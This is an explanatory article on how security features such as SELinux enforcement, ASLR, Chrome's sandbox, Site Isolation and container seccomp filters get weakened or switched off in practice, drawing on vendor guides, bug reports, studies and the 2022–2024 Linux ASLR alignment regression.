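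Processor time was a smaller problem, and developers reduced it early. SELinux used to recheck a program's permission every time the program read or wrote an open file. In September 2007 developers changed it to recheck only if the labels or the policy had changed. In benchmarks this cut the overhead on reads and writes to a fifth on Pentium processors and a tenth on SuperH, a processor used in small devices. These figures cover only SELinux's own overhead, so they don't show how much it slowed whole programs. An earlier change had saved about 8 megabytes of kernel memory under Fedora's narrower policy.

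Labelling can still cause noticeable delays in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. When a container starts, the software that runs it may have to relabel every file in the container's storage, which can take a long time if there are many files, especially on a remote disk. Kubernetes' *SELinux Volume Label Changes goes GA (and likely implications in v1.37)* (2026) describes a faster method, which gives the whole storage volume one label as it is attached and takes the same time however many files there are. The developers expected to make this method the default in version 1.37. Because it can stop a container from starting if another container with a different label shares its storage, they added a way to opt out and a tool that warns administrators about conflicts.

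Kubernetes skips relabelling files on machines where SELinux is disabled. SELinux is still enabled in permissive mode, so a machine in that mode may spend time relabelling files without getting any protection.

### Installation guides that weaken SELinux

Kubernetes' *Installing kubeadm*, for version 1.36, includes commands to put SELinux into permissive mode on Red Hat-style systems, with a comment that this is "effectively disabling it". The guide says this is necessary until Kubernetes supports SELinux better, because containers need access to the host's files, which some networking add-ons require. It says readers can leave SELinux on if they know how to configure it, but warns that it may need settings the installation tool doesn't support.

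This workaround has lasted a long time. An earlier version of the instructions changed the mode only until the next restart. Georgiev, in *install-kubeadm*, added the command that makes the change permanent, because a machine that restarted in enforcing mode could break the cluster. That was before September 2023, when Kubernetes froze the package repository those instructions used. Kubernetes developers have meanwhile spent years making SELinux labelling faster. *KEP-1710*, the design document for that work, describes SELinux as a barrier that keeps someone who escapes a container from reaching the host or other containers, but people who copy the standard installation commands lose that barrier.

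Cloudera, which sells software for storing and analysing very large datasets, has changed its advice several times. *Disabling SELinux*, written for version 5.4, told customers "You must disable SELinux on each host", although its steps only set permissive mode. By version 6.1, *Setting SELinux mode* recommended permissive mode only to customers who were having trouble, and explained how to return to enforcing mode afterwards. Cloudera's more recent *SELinux* lists support for permissive mode and recommends disabling SELinux entirely until the cluster is running. Cloudera therefore seems to support enforcing mode less now than it did in version 6.1.

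Vendors have given different advice about using SELinux with SAP's HANA database, which many large companies use to run their finances and operations. SAP's old guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6, quoted in Red Hat's *Why SELinux has to be disabled on RHEL before installing SAP HANA?*, told customers to disable SELinux. For version 9, Red Hat recommends enforcing mode. SAP still doesn't supply an SELinux policy for HANA, so Red Hat's *Using SELinux for SAP HANA* tells administrators to exclude the database's folders from protection and turn on a boolean called `selinuxuser_execmod`, which lets ordinary programs use libraries that modify their own code in memory. The rest of the machine keeps most of its protection. Red Hat adds that SAP "reserves the right to disable SELinux" if a customer runs into problems with it.

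SUSE, another large Linux company, relaxes SELinux for more of the system. Its Enterprise Server 16.0 normally starts in enforcing mode, but installing any of its package sets for SAP software puts the whole machine into permissive mode. According to SUSE's *Using SELinux with SAP Workloads*, this gives administrators a chance to find and fix problems before SELinux starts blocking anything. SUSE also exempts SAP's programs from the policy, so permissive mode mainly removes protection from everything else on the machine. Administrators who run HANA may return to enforcing mode once they have tested it, but SUSE requires machines with other SAP software to stay permissive.

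Less prominent products come with similar instructions. Chef requires permissive mode on machines that run its Chef 360 platform and calls its SELinux support experimental. *Additional Setup*, from the business software company IFS, tells customers to set permissive mode on servers for Oracle's database. Kunpeng DevKit, a set of programming tools, checks whether enforcing mode is off, and Kunpeng's *Disabling SELinux* explains how to turn it off.

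The vendors that explain this advice cite file access, missing policies or programs that nobody has tested in enforcing mode. None of these guides gives slowness as the reason. A vendor that wants its product to work under SELinux has to write a policy, test it and help customers whose machines differ from the test machines. Telling customers to set permissive mode takes one line, and if an attacker later gets in, the customer suffers most of the damage.

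Some vendors do the extra work needed to keep SELinux on. Rancher, which makes software for managing Kubernetes, offers a package of SELinux policies that give its components the access they need. Google Cloud's *Secure your containers using SELinux* explains how to run Google's Kubernetes product with SELinux on. Kubernetes can therefore work with SELinux in enforcing mode if someone prepares the policy.

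Customers may also receive servers with SELinux already turned off. The hosting companies Linode and Vultr used to supply Fedora servers this way, although Fedora turns SELinux on by default. Ctrl.blog's *Linode and Vultr no longer disables SELinux in Fedora Server* describes one customer's frustration at discovering this at both companies, which later changed their settings.

### How many machines enforced it

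The best public count comes from Smolt, a program through which Fedora users could volunteer information about their computers. Morris got a count for Fedora 8 alone, which showed SELinux enabled on 94% of machines, including those in permissive mode. The first results, in February 2008, had covered 347,347 machines and shown it enabled on only 46.7%. Morris pointed out in *SELinux smolt stats* (2008) that Fedora had started collecting this information only with Fedora 8. Dan Walsh, another SELinux developer, explained in the same discussion that Smolt counted machines with no data as disabled.

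By December 2008 Smolt was recording the mode as well. Anderson (2008), in *SElinux on upgraded machines*, posted figures for about 175,000 machines:

| Recorded mode | Share of machines |
|---|---|
| Enforcing | 75.7% |
| Disabled | 9.9% |
| "Targeted" | 8.2% |
| Permissive | 3.1% |
| Not installed | 3.1% |

"Targeted" is the name of a policy, not a mode, so those machines could have been either enforcing or permissive. The share in enforcing mode was therefore between about 76% and 84%.

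Most of the participating Fedora users left SELinux on, at a time when it had a reputation for being difficult. The default setting was probably a major reason, and Fedora still has a release test to check that a new installation starts in enforcing mode. Kreuter (2008) warned in *SELinux smolt stats* that the sample was not representative of Fedora users in general. The sample is now 18 years old, and it is an even weaker guide to company servers running products like SAP's.

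Kreuter also suggested that some machines might have stayed unprotected because turning SELinux on for the first time means scanning the entire disk to label every file, which people with large disks might not bother to do. Switching SELinux off is much quicker, so a temporary decision to disable it can easily become permanent.

### A test with 39 users

In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) tested how well people could write their own security policies. They recruited 46 people, mostly from IT students, a Linux user group and a security association, and analysed the results of the 39 who finished. Each participant used three systems in random order: SELinux, a simpler alternative called AppArmor, and FBAC-LSM, which the researchers had designed. With each, participants had to restrict the Opera web browser and a Tetris game that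 secretly behaved like malware. They watched training videos first and could ask for help.

| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |
| Participants who created an enforced policy for Opera | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Enforced policies under which Opera still ran | 3 | 14 | 34 |
| Average time spent, in minutes | 45 | 29 | 40 |

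Only three of the 31 participants with usable SELinux results ended up with a browser that was both restricted and working. Another three wrote a policy but left it in permissive mode. SELinux's policy tool created new policies in that mode, and users had to edit a file by hand to enforce them. Seven more virtual machines froze at startup, apparently because of rules participants had written, and the researchers excluded them from the count.

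AppArmor was faster partly because some participants paid little attention. It listed everything the program had tried to do and asked them to allow or deny each item, and some clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Of the participants who got an AppArmor policy working for the game, 74% had let the game read the file that holds the machine's scrambled passwords. Security professionals and Linux administrators were among those who noticed nothing suspicious. Broad allow-rules in coding agents raise a similar problem.

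The comparison may favor FBAC-LSM, because its designers ran the study and chose the tasks, although they didn't tell participants that it was theirs. Writing a policy from scratch is also much harder than correcting a label, and most people don't have to do it because SELinux has a standard policy. But a company whose vendor supplies no policy faces roughly the same task as the study's participants. Its administrators may know more than the participants did, but a product like HANA is also far more complicated than a browser.

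### Why enforcement held on Android

Google requires SELinux in its compatibility rules for Android, which manufacturers must follow for their devices to count as Android-compatible. The rules for Android 12.1, in the Android Open Source Project's *Security Features*, require enforcing mode for the whole device and for every program category, including any the manufacturer adds. The project's *Kernel Security Features* set the same requirements for Android 8.1.

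Google also limits how far manufacturers can loosen the policy. The policy includes "neverallow" rules, which list kinds of access that no other rule may grant. If a manufacturer adds a rule that conflicts with one of these, the policy fails to compile. Manufacturers may not change or remove the neverallow rules, but they can still write overly generous rules for their own programs within those limits.

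Android's developers had several advantages over the people who maintain SELinux for ordinary Linux machines. They write the core policy themselves and ask manufacturers to submit changes to it. They also know which system programs are on the phone. A manufacturer that adds a background program has to write a policy for it, but can do so in the factory, with the exact hardware and software that customers will use. The Android Open Source Project recommends using the errors logged during development to correct the software and the policy before enforcing the policy.

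Ordinary apps could have undermined this arrangement, since millions of them come from developers who know nothing about SELinux. The Android Open Source Project's *Customize SELinux* therefore requires that apps work without modification. It also tells manufacturers not to let phone owners, or companies that manage their employees' phones, customise the policy. An app developer can't solve a problem by telling users to switch to permissive mode, because normal phones have no setting for it.

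Updates could also cause trouble, because Google and the manufacturer each write part of the policy. If Google renamed a label, a manufacturer's older rules might stop working. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Policy compatibility*, since Android 8.0 developers have had to keep the two parts separate, and Android has kept a list that matches old labels to new ones.

Android moved most of the work from users to Google and the manufacturers. Manufacturers had a strong reason to do their share, because a device that failed the compatibility tests could not ship with Google's app store. Red Hat and SUSE have no comparable leverage over SAP, whose customers may choose a Linux distribution because it runs SAP's software.

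### Windows games on openSUSE

The openSUSE project has recently tried to keep enforcement on in a system that, unlike Android, lets people install and change almost anything. In February 2025, its Tumbleweed distribution made SELinux the default for new installations. The project's *SELinux* (2025) explains that the developers considered SELinux more comprehensive than the alternatives. New users of Leap 16, another openSUSE distribution, can no longer choose AppArmor during installation, although the *Release notes* say they can enable it afterwards.

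The change to Tumbleweed stopped Windows games from working. People play these games on Linux through software such as Steam and Lutris, and some Windows libraries need to modify their own code in memory. SELinux blocks this because attackers use the same ability to run their own code. Players could fix the problem by turning on `selinuxuser_execmod`, a boolean that HANA also needs, but they first had to learn that it existed.

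The developers created a small package that turns the boolean on, and made Steam and Lutris install it automatically, so players don't have to know anything about SELinux. Machines without Steam or Lutris keep the stricter setting, because the developers didn't want to weaken servers and other machines that would never run a game. Anyone who gets Steam or Lutris as a Flatpak, a separate packaging format that openSUSE doesn't control, still has to install the package by hand.

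This is a much smaller concession than permissive mode, but the boolean applies to every program that the policy doesn't otherwise restrict, not only to games. On a desktop, that includes most of what the user runs. The developers say they aim to learn what games need and make these changes more secure over time, but so far they have had to loosen the policy further. openSUSE's *File README.md of Package selinux-policy-targeted-gaming*, an early description, lists a second boolean, which lets programs run code from the stack, an area of memory meant for temporary data. openSUSE's later *selinux-policy-gaming* adds a third, which does the same for the heap, where programs keep longer-lived data.

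## Address randomisation and its exceptions

An administrator can check whether SELinux is on with one command. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) is harder to check, because it can lose most of its effect while its setting still shows it as on. This happened on Linux in 2022, when developers tried to make programs faster by changing how the system loads large files. Some machines then went about two years without effective randomisation of their most important library.

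### What an attacker has to guess

Many attacks begin with a bug that lets someone overwrite part of a program's memory, often allowing them to change which code the program runs next. *Exploiting Linux and PaX ASLR's weaknesses on 32- and 64-bit systems* (Marco, 2016) gives the example of redirecting a program to `exec()`, a function that starts another program. The function is in a shared library, a file of code that many programs use. If the library always loads at the same address, this is trivial, because the attacker can look up the address on a similar machine. With address space layout randomisation (ASLR) on, the kernel picks new locations for the program, its libraries, its stack and its heap, and a jump to the old address usually crashes the program. *Six Facts about Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows* (Thompson, 2020) describes overcoming ASLR as a precondition for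 exploiting virtually all modern bugs of this kind.

Engineers measure the randomness in bits of entropy. With n bits, there are 2ⁿ equally likely locations. The average number of guesses an attacker needs depends on whether the location changes between attempts:

location changes after every attempt: average guesses = 2ⁿ

location stays the same: average guesses = (2ⁿ + 1) ÷ 2

If the location stays the same between attempts, the attacker can rule out each wrong address, which roughly halves the average number of guesses needed. Linux distributions commonly used 8 bits of randomness for the libraries of 32-bit programs and 28 bits for those of 64-bit programs. The table also includes 19 bits, the amount left for large 64-bit libraries after the 2022 change.

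| Random bits | Possible locations | Average guesses, same location | Average guesses, new location each time | Time at one guess a second, new location each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 128.5 | 256 | 4 minutes |
| 19 | 524,288 | about 262,000 | about 524,000 | 6 days |
| 28 | 268,435,456 | about 134 million | about 268 million | 8.5 years |

Each bit of randomness lost from an address halves the number of attempts an attacker needs to find it. *NotCVE-2024-0001* describes an old Linux flaw that left one bit of the stack's address the same on every run.

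Servers don't always choose a new memory layout for each connection. Ubuntu 24.04's SSH server, which lets people log in over a network, randomised its memory only once, when the machine started, because its developers had turned off a feature that would have given each connection a new layout. Launchpad's *Investigate ASLR re-randomization being disabled for children* quotes the security company Qualys, which discovered this and called it "generally a bad idea", although the change happened to protect the server from the attack Qualys was studying.

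These figures assume that the attacker has to guess. A separate bug may reveal an address, and since a library moves as a single block, one address inside it is enough to work out all the others. More bits of randomness would not help then. But when the attacker does have to guess, most wrong guesses crash the program, so the attack needs a program that restarts by itself and an administrator who overlooks thousands of crashes.

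### Building programs that can move

ASLR can only move a program that works at any address. Compilers traditionally wrote fixed addresses into programs, so each program had to load at the location the compiler had assumed. A position-independent executable (PIE) works out the addresses of its code and data from wherever it is loaded. If a program is not built this way, the kernel can still move its libraries, but the main program's code stays at an address attackers know.

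PIE slowed down 32-bit machines. A program compiled this way reserves one register, a small storage slot inside the processor, to keep track of its own location. Because 32-bit x86 processors have only eight registers, losing one can slow a program, while 64-bit x86 processors have 16 (Zatoichi's Engineering Blog, 2017). Payer's 2012 paper *Too much PIE is bad for performance* measured the slowdown with a standard set of processor benchmarks on an Intel Core i7. The slowdown averaged 10% on 32-bit code and reached 26% for some programs. A quick test of 64-bit code in the same paper gave an average of about 3.6%. These benchmarks keep the processor busy all the time, so a program that mostly waits for the disk or the network would probably have slowed down less.

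Most programs on 32-bit x86 Linux therefore stayed at fixed addresses. Fedora's engineering committee required PIE and other protections only for a "conservative list" of packages (Red Hat, *Position Independent Executables (PIE)*), and left the choice for other packages to their maintainers. In a discussion among Arch Linux developers, Allan (2012) cited benchmarks showing a 5–10% performance loss on 32-bit machines and suggested making PIE the default only on 64-bit machines. On 32-bit machines, maintainers would turn it on by hand for programs that were especially exposed to attack, such as the Apache web server and Firefox. This was a sensible division of the work, though it relied on maintainers to recognise which programs were exposed.

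Fedora developers had a similar debate in 2015 over whether to build every package with PIE. In a message quoted in *F22 System Wide Change* (Jelinek, 2015), Miloslav Trmač was "quite convinced" of the case for PIE on 64-bit machines. For 32-bit machines, Trmač was torn between thinking the overhead was too high and thinking that performance no longer mattered enough to justify a separate default.

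The argument was largely over by 2017, when a note added to This Time Self-Hosted's *The PIE is not exactly a lie…* (2009) reported that Arch, and probably most distributions that ship ready-built programs, now built everything as position-independent executables. Developers who had objected to the overhead didn't have to change their minds, because most of their users had moved to processors where it was small.

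glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, still let users make a narrower trade of security for speed. Some 64-bit processors run code slightly faster when libraries are at low addresses, and the setting `LD_PREFER_MAP_32BIT_EXEC` makes glibc prefer those addresses. There are far fewer low addresses, so the libraries' locations are easier to guess. A user might reasonably accept that risk for one program. But Freexian's *CVE-2019-19126* records that glibc versions before 2.31 also applied the setting when an ordinary user started a program that runs with higher privileges. An attacker with an account on the machine could therefore use the setting to weaken address randomisation in these programs, which needed the protection most.

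### The 2022 change to large files

The kernel normally manages memory in 4-kilobyte pages, but it can also use huge pages of 2 megabytes, which are faster because the processor has fewer address lookups to store. A huge page has to start at a multiple of 2 megabytes. Linux already aligned some special kinds of file this way, and William Kucharski of Oracle wrote a patch to do the same for ordinary files. The patch's description (Kucharski 2022, *mm/readahead*) is one sentence about following the same rules for both kinds, and doesn't mention ASLR.

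Another developer asked whether every file would now be aligned to the larger boundary. Wilcox (2022), in *mm/readahead*, replied that only big enough files would be, and that the alignment could be valuable even for fonts. Kucharski's patch entered the kernel in March 2022 and reached users with Linux 5.18.

It reduced randomness because an address that is a multiple of 2 megabytes always ends in 21 zero bits. An address that is a multiple of 4 kilobytes ends in only 12. The kernel therefore had nine fewer bits to randomise:

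64-bit programs: 28 − 9 = 19 bits left

32-bit programs: 8 − 9 < 0, so none left

The patch affected only files of at least 2 megabytes, but glibc's main library, which nearly every program uses, had recently grown just past that size on several distributions. Miller's *ASLRn't* (2024) demonstrated the effect by starting a small program 1,000 times and recording where the library loaded. On a 64-bit system, the last 21 bits of the address never changed. The 32-bit version of the library loaded at `f7c00000` every time.

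Developers could have foreseen this, because Micay (2014), in *Offset2lib*, warned on a public security mailing list that a program asking for memory aligned to 4 megabytes could wipe out 10 bits of randomness for later requests. The change also did not make glibc any faster. Weimer (2024), in *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch*, explained that the library loads as several segments, each smaller than 2 megabytes, so none of them can use a huge page. But the kernel is given only the total size when it chooses the address.

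### Two years to a working fix

People noticed the problem fairly quickly. Ubuntu has an automated security test that starts a program several times and compares the addresses. On an early build with Linux 5.19, the test printed "ASLR not functional", according to Launchpad's *test_021_aslr_dapper_libs*. A follow-up by Lin (2022) shows that Ubuntu's testers had seen the same failure on another kernel by 5 September 2022.

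Debian users found the problem independently. Wilk (2022) reported in *linux-image-amd64* on 15 November 2022 that large files always loaded at the same address in 32-bit programs, and three days later identified the patch responsible. A Debian maintainer asked Wilk to tell the kernel's developers. In January 2023 Wilk answered, "Don't count on me. Sorry!", and the maintainer accepted that Debian would now have to tell them. Nobody posted in the thread again for a year.

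The next message, in January 2024, linked to Miller's article. Miller had noticed the weaker 64-bit randomisation while designing a puzzle for a hacking competition, and learned about the 32-bit problem from Ubuntu's bug report. The article gave the problem a name that later reports on the Linux fixes used.

That month a kernel developer, Yang Shi, wrote a patch that stopped forcing the larger alignment on 32-bit programs. It went into Linux 6.8 and an update to the older 6.1 series (Debian, *CVE-2024-26621*). The patch worked for 32-bit programs on 64-bit kernels, but a 32-bit x86 kernel still loaded the library at the same address every time. Perez (2024), in *mm: huge_memory*, found that this happened because the patch checked for `CONFIG_32BIT`, a setting that 32-bit x86 kernels don't use.

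Nobody seems to have noticed the mistake until July 2024, when Qualys published an attack on OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH server. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) describes a bug that let an attacker take full control of a machine without logging in. The attacker had to interrupt the server at exactly the right moment, which took about 10,000 attempts on average, or three to four hours on a 32-bit Debian system that allowed 100 connections every two minutes. The attacker also needed glibc's address, which Qualys could guess correctly half the time, so the whole attack took six to eight hours.

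If the library had kept eight random bits, each lucky interruption would have had a 1 in 256 chance of using the right address, and the attack would have taken about five weeks. Qualys had also begun work on a 64-bit version of the attack, which it found "much harder because of the stronger ASLR".

A week later, Dormann (2024) pointed out in *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch* that the attack had been practical because ASLR was so weak on 32-bit x86, and that the January patch had not fixed that weakness. Perez found the mistake three days later, and Shi (2024) corrected it in *mm: huge_memory* by changing one line. The mistake got its own vulnerability number in August (OSV, *CVE-2024-42258*, 2024).

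Getting someone to act took the longest. An automated test had caught the fault within about six months of the patch, and Wilk had traced it in three days. But a failed ASLR test doesn't stop anyone's program from working, and the people who could see the failure didn't maintain the code. Nobody noticed before the January patch went out that it did nothing on 32-bit kernels either, although running a program twice and comparing two numbers would have shown this.

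### More bits instead of a repair

Shi's patches did nothing for 64-bit programs, whose large libraries still load at multiples of 2 megabytes. Dormann estimated that this alignment reduced the randomness of their addresses from about 29 bits to about 20. He wrote that 20 "may be considered" fine and that the benefits of the change might outweigh the risk. He is probably right about attackers who have to guess a whole address over a network. But Miller pointed out that the loss still matters when a bug lets an attacker overwrite only the end of an address. The last two bytes of a large library's address used to include four random bits and now include none, so an attacker who can change just those two bytes no longer has to guess.

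Ubuntu compensated by raising the number of random bits. Pisati (2023) applied the change in October 2023, in *LP: #1983357 - 32-bit ASLR*. It had been proposed by Cascardo, the Canonical engineer who had earlier held back the seccomp change. On one user's machine, according to Launchpad, the setting rose from 28 bits to 32 for 64-bit programs and from 8 to 16 for 32-bit programs. After subtracting the nine lost bits, large libraries have 23 random bits in 64-bit programs and 7 in 32-bit programs. This gives 32-bit programs back nearly all of their original 8 bits, but the extra bits are at the front of the address, so they don't help against an attacker who overwrites the end of it.

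Cascardo had warned that some programs might fail to load or to get memory. ThreadSanitizer, a tool for finding bugs in code that does several things at once, did fail. It expects a program's memory to fall within certain ranges, and with 32 random bits the memory often fell outside them. Launchpad's *ThreadSanitizer* records that putting the setting back to 28 made the tool work again. The setting covers the whole machine, so a programmer who lowers it for one debugging tool also cuts the randomisation of large libraries in every other program back to 19 bits.

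SUSE's Martin Doucha wrote a test to catch this kind of loss in future. By default, it passes if a library's address has at least 8 random bits, which a 64-bit system has even with the fault. A strict mode also checks for normal alignment. In *Add test for ASLRn't bug* (Doucha, 2024), a reviewer asked why the strict mode wasn't part of the regular run. Doucha answered that the strict test would keep failing, "possibly forever", because distributions had decided to add random bits "instead of fixing the bug".

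### Old programs that became predictable

Miller's article prompted Mathias Krause, who works on the hardened Linux kernel grsecurity, to look for related problems. In *Toolchain Necromancy*, Krause (2024) found that ASLR had also been losing bits of randomness for another reason. The problem began in 2001 with the linker, which assembles a finished program from its parts. For many years, the standard linker marked 64-bit x86 programs as needing an alignment of 1 or 2 megabytes. This had no effect at the time because the kernel ignored the marking.

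In Linux 5.10, developers made the kernel follow the alignment marking, again so that programs could use huge pages. Their description of the change, *fs/binfmt_elf*, acknowledges that it "limits the number of bits usable for ASLR" in programs built with the larger alignment. They seem to have assumed that only programmers who deliberately asked for the alignment would get it. In version 2.35, glibc's library loader began to follow the marking as well.

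A program that had been properly randomised for years could therefore become easier to attack when its owner updated the rest of the system. Current linkers no longer add the marking, but old files still carry it. On a test version of Debian, Krause found five font utilities that nobody had rebuilt. Krause also found many affected files in the Linux versions of Slack and VMware Workstation. Software companies often build on old systems so that their programs will run on as many distributions as possible. Customers can run Krause's script to find such files, but only the company can rebuild them.

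In March 2026, developers did discuss the drawback in time. In *elf*, Arif proposed a larger alignment on Arm processors to improve speed. A reviewer, WANG Rui, said that reviewers of similar glibc changes had repeatedly raised the loss of randomness, and suggested applying the alignment only to programs that could benefit. Arif agreed and posted a version that doesn't change the alignment of small programs. If the 2022 patch had checked the size of each segment in this way, glibc would have kept its random bits.

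### A predictable map in Android's kernel

The kernel randomises its own location too, so that an attacker who has found a bug in it doesn't know where its data is. *Defeating KASLR by Doing Nothing at All* (2025), from Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious software flaws, showed that on many Android phones an attacker can get around this protection without learning the kernel's randomised location.

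The kernel keeps a second view of memory, called the linear map, in which every physical location appears in order. On Android phones this map always starts at the same address. Linux lets a running system add memory, and Android uses this feature to share memory with virtual machines. Address space on these phones is limited, so the kernel starts the map as low as possible to leave room for up to 256 gigabytes. According to Project Zero, developers could have supported added memory and still randomised the map, but decided not to do the engineering work.

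Google's Pixel phones also loaded the kernel at the same physical location at every start, so anyone could calculate where a given piece of kernel data would appear in the linear map. Project Zero worked out the address of one setting on a Pixel 9, restarted the phone, and found the setting at the same address. An attacker can't run code from the linear map, but many attacks only need to read and change data.

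Some other phones, such as Samsung's S25, do load the kernel at a random physical location. Project Zero tested whether the fixed map still helped attackers when the kernel's position was random. It ran a program that filled about 5 gigabytes of memory on a Samsung S23 100 times, restarting the phone each time. The program controlled some of the same memory locations in all 100 runs, so an attacker could put false kernel data in one of them and know its address in advance. The results would be less reliable on a phone that had been on for weeks.

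Project Zero reported both weaknesses, and the Linux and Pixel teams replied that the behaviour was intended. Their view has some merit. Project Zero itself had written three years earlier that kernel randomisation no longer worked well against attackers who can already run programs on the same x86 machine, because they can find the kernel by timing the processor. But Project Zero had not seen anyone use that method against Android outside a laboratory, and the fixed addresses had made its own attack much simpler.

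Linux developers have since dealt with part of the problem. In June, Deacon (2026, *arm64*) accepted 15 patches by Ard Biesheuvel, who had noted that a "substantial fraction" of Android phones may place the kernel at the start of memory. The patches remove the kernel's own data from the linear map, so its address there is no longer useful to an attacker. They don't move the map, so filling memory with false data, as on the Samsung phone, should still work.

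## Isolation switched off in browsers, containers and Windows PCs

Address randomisation makes it harder for an attacker to take over a program. Isolation limits the damage from a takeover by restricting what the program can reach. Browsers and containers use it to run code that nobody has checked, as does a coding agent's sandbox. Windows uses it to keep malicious code out of the kernel. People have switched it off in browsers, containers and Windows, either because software wouldn't start or because they wanted more speed.

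### Chrome's sandbox and the no-sandbox flag

Almost every web page runs code written by strangers. Chrome handles pages in separate processes called renderers, and its developers assume that an attacker will sometimes take one over through a bug. A sandbox blocks a hijacked renderer from accessing the user's files and devices.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the sandbox's two layers on Linux in *Linux Sandboxing*. The outer layer normally uses user namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own restricted view of the system. The inner layer is a seccomp filter, which limits the system calls the renderer can make.

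Chrome needs permission to create user namespaces, and a container often doesn't have it. Developers often run into this problem when they use Puppeteer, a library that lets a script control Chrome, for example to test a website or save pages as PDFs. Browserless' *How to run Puppeteer in Docker without the crashes* explains that without this permission Chrome exits with the message "No usable sandbox!". Chrome also won't start with its sandbox on if the script runs as root, Linux's administrator account, according to an error message in a bug report that Lightrun republished.

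Both error messages mention the `--no-sandbox` flag, which starts Chrome without the sandbox. In *Cannot launch puppeteer browser instance in docker image*, a developer describes a program that worked until it ran in a Docker container. Chrome's error message recommended the flag to anyone who wanted to "live dangerously" and needed "an immediate workaround". The warning is clear, but the message also gives a developer with a broken program the quickest fix. Pages look the same with the sandbox off, so nothing later prompts the developer to turn it back on.

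The danger depends on which pages the browser opens. A script that only prints a company's own invoices poses little risk. A service that takes screenshots of any address a customer submits is running strangers' code, and an attacker who hijacks a renderer there gets all the access of the account that started Chrome, which may include the passwords and keys the service uses. According to Chromium, the outer layer also stops a renderer from tampering with other processes, so without it one hijacked page could interfere with the rest of the browser. It is hard to tell how many programs run Chrome like this, because most of the scripts are private.

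Developers can keep the sandbox around each web page, but the usual way of doing so weakens the container around the whole browser. Puppeteer offers a ready-made Docker image that runs Chrome with its sandbox on, but users have to start it with a permission called `SYS_ADMIN`. Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, and `SYS_ADMIN` is one of the broadest. Rahman, Shamim and colleagues warn in *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests* that granting it makes breaking out of a container easier.

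Browserless mentions a narrower solution, a custom seccomp profile that lets the container make the system call Chrome needs. This grants much less privilege than `SYS_ADMIN`, but someone has to write the profile and install it on every machine that runs the container, whereas the flag takes one line in the script.

### Site Isolation on desktops and phones

The sandbox can't protect data that is already inside the renderer. Chrome used to let pages from different websites share a renderer, so a malicious page could use Spectre to read another site's data from their shared memory. Site Isolation puts each site in its own process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019), a paper from Google, argues that the old arrangement was no longer enough against the threats browsers faced.

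Chromium's *Site Isolation* records that Google turned the feature on for all sites in desktop Chrome 67. Google did this in 2018 despite a substantial overhead. In early tests, Chrome used about 20% more memory with the feature fully on, according to gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission*. Mozilla then began building the same protection into Firefox, which gHacks called a "mammoth project" that needed work from nearly every Firefox engineering team.

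Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) explains that Chrome 77 for Android isolated only sites where users enter passwords. This was a reasonable compromise because phones have less memory to spare, but it left out sites that hold private information without asking for a password. In the same version, Google strengthened Site Isolation on desktop to also help against renderers that an attacker had fully compromised.

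Site Isolation and the sandbox came from the same company but affected users very differently. Site Isolation uses extra memory, which rarely stops a browser from working, and few people would trace a slightly slower computer to a security feature. But if the sandbox lacks a permission it needs, Chrome doesn't start at all, and the developer who sees the failure can turn the sandbox off immediately.

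### Privileged containers

Containers on one machine share its kernel, so their isolation depends on which operations the kernel blocks. Docker, the best-known container tool, gives each container 14 capabilities by default and applies a seccomp filter that blocks 44 of more than 300 system calls, according to *BEACON* (2025). Most programs never need the blocked calls.

Privileged mode removes most of these restrictions. In Kubernetes, a developer turns it on with one line, `privileged: true`. Rahman and colleagues quote an expert who called this "the most dangerous flag in the history of computing", because the program still appears to be in a container even though its protections are off. DevOpsCube's *Seccomp in Kubernetes* points out that Kubernetes doesn't apply seccomp filters to privileged containers, so an administrator can't restore protection by adding one.

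Developers often grant too much access to avoid working out which permissions a program needs, according to *KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Error messages give them little help. In DevOpsCube's demonstration, a filter blocked the system call that creates folders, and the user saw only "Bad system call (core dumped)". A developer could spend hours finding the one permission a large program is missing, while privileged mode grants all of them at once.

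Researchers have nevertheless found few privileged containers in configuration files. Rahman and colleagues searched 2,039 files from 92 open-source projects. In *On Prescription or Off Prescription?*, Shamim, Hu and Rahman checked two smaller samples by hand, one from an unnamed company.

| Source of the files | Files checked | Files with a privileged container |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects on GitLab | 449 | 9 (2.0%) |
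| Open-source projects on GitHub | 1,590 | 1 (0.06%) |
| Open-source projects using Amazon's Kubernetes service | 356 | 8 (2.2%) |
| One company | 188 | 1 (0.5%) |

A larger study, *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026), found 14,375 misconfigurations in 10,000 files, with severe ones, such as privileged containers, making up a small share.

Some of these containers probably do need unusual access. The researchers' examples include a plug-in for Amazon's file storage, a file server and several networking components, all of which may have to change settings on the host machine. But these containers rarely need every power that privileged mode gives them. Even low percentages leave a risk, because an attacker may need only one such container. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single privileged container was enough to take over a whole cluster, the group of machines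 that Kubernetes manages together.

Developers much more often leave the default permissions alone. Of the 150 projects with containers that Liu and colleagues examined, 112 didn't set capabilities anywhere, so their containers kept the container software's defaults. Only 29 projects dropped all capabilities in at least one configuration file, as security guides recommend. Liu and colleagues also built a tool that works out which capabilities a program uses. In a test on ten projects, it removed 55% of capabilities on average, so even the defaults seem to grant more than programs need.

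### Why Kubernetes left the filter off

From 2016, Kubernetes disabled the seccomp filter that Docker applied by default, according to Datadog's *What's new for security in Kubernetes 1.27*. A developer who moved a program from Docker to Kubernetes could lose the filter without changing any security setting. Developers could turn it back on for each container, but Datadog calls this laborious.

In August 2021 the project introduced an easier way to turn the filter on. Kubernetes' *Enable seccomp for all workloads with a new v1.22 alpha feature* (2021) explains that containers normally ran as "Unconfined", meaning with no filter. The new option let an administrator change a machine's default to "RuntimeDefault", the standard filter supplied by the container software. The article describes the old default as necessary for compatibility, but says that it made programs more likely to run with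 no filter and that this should be fixed in the long term.

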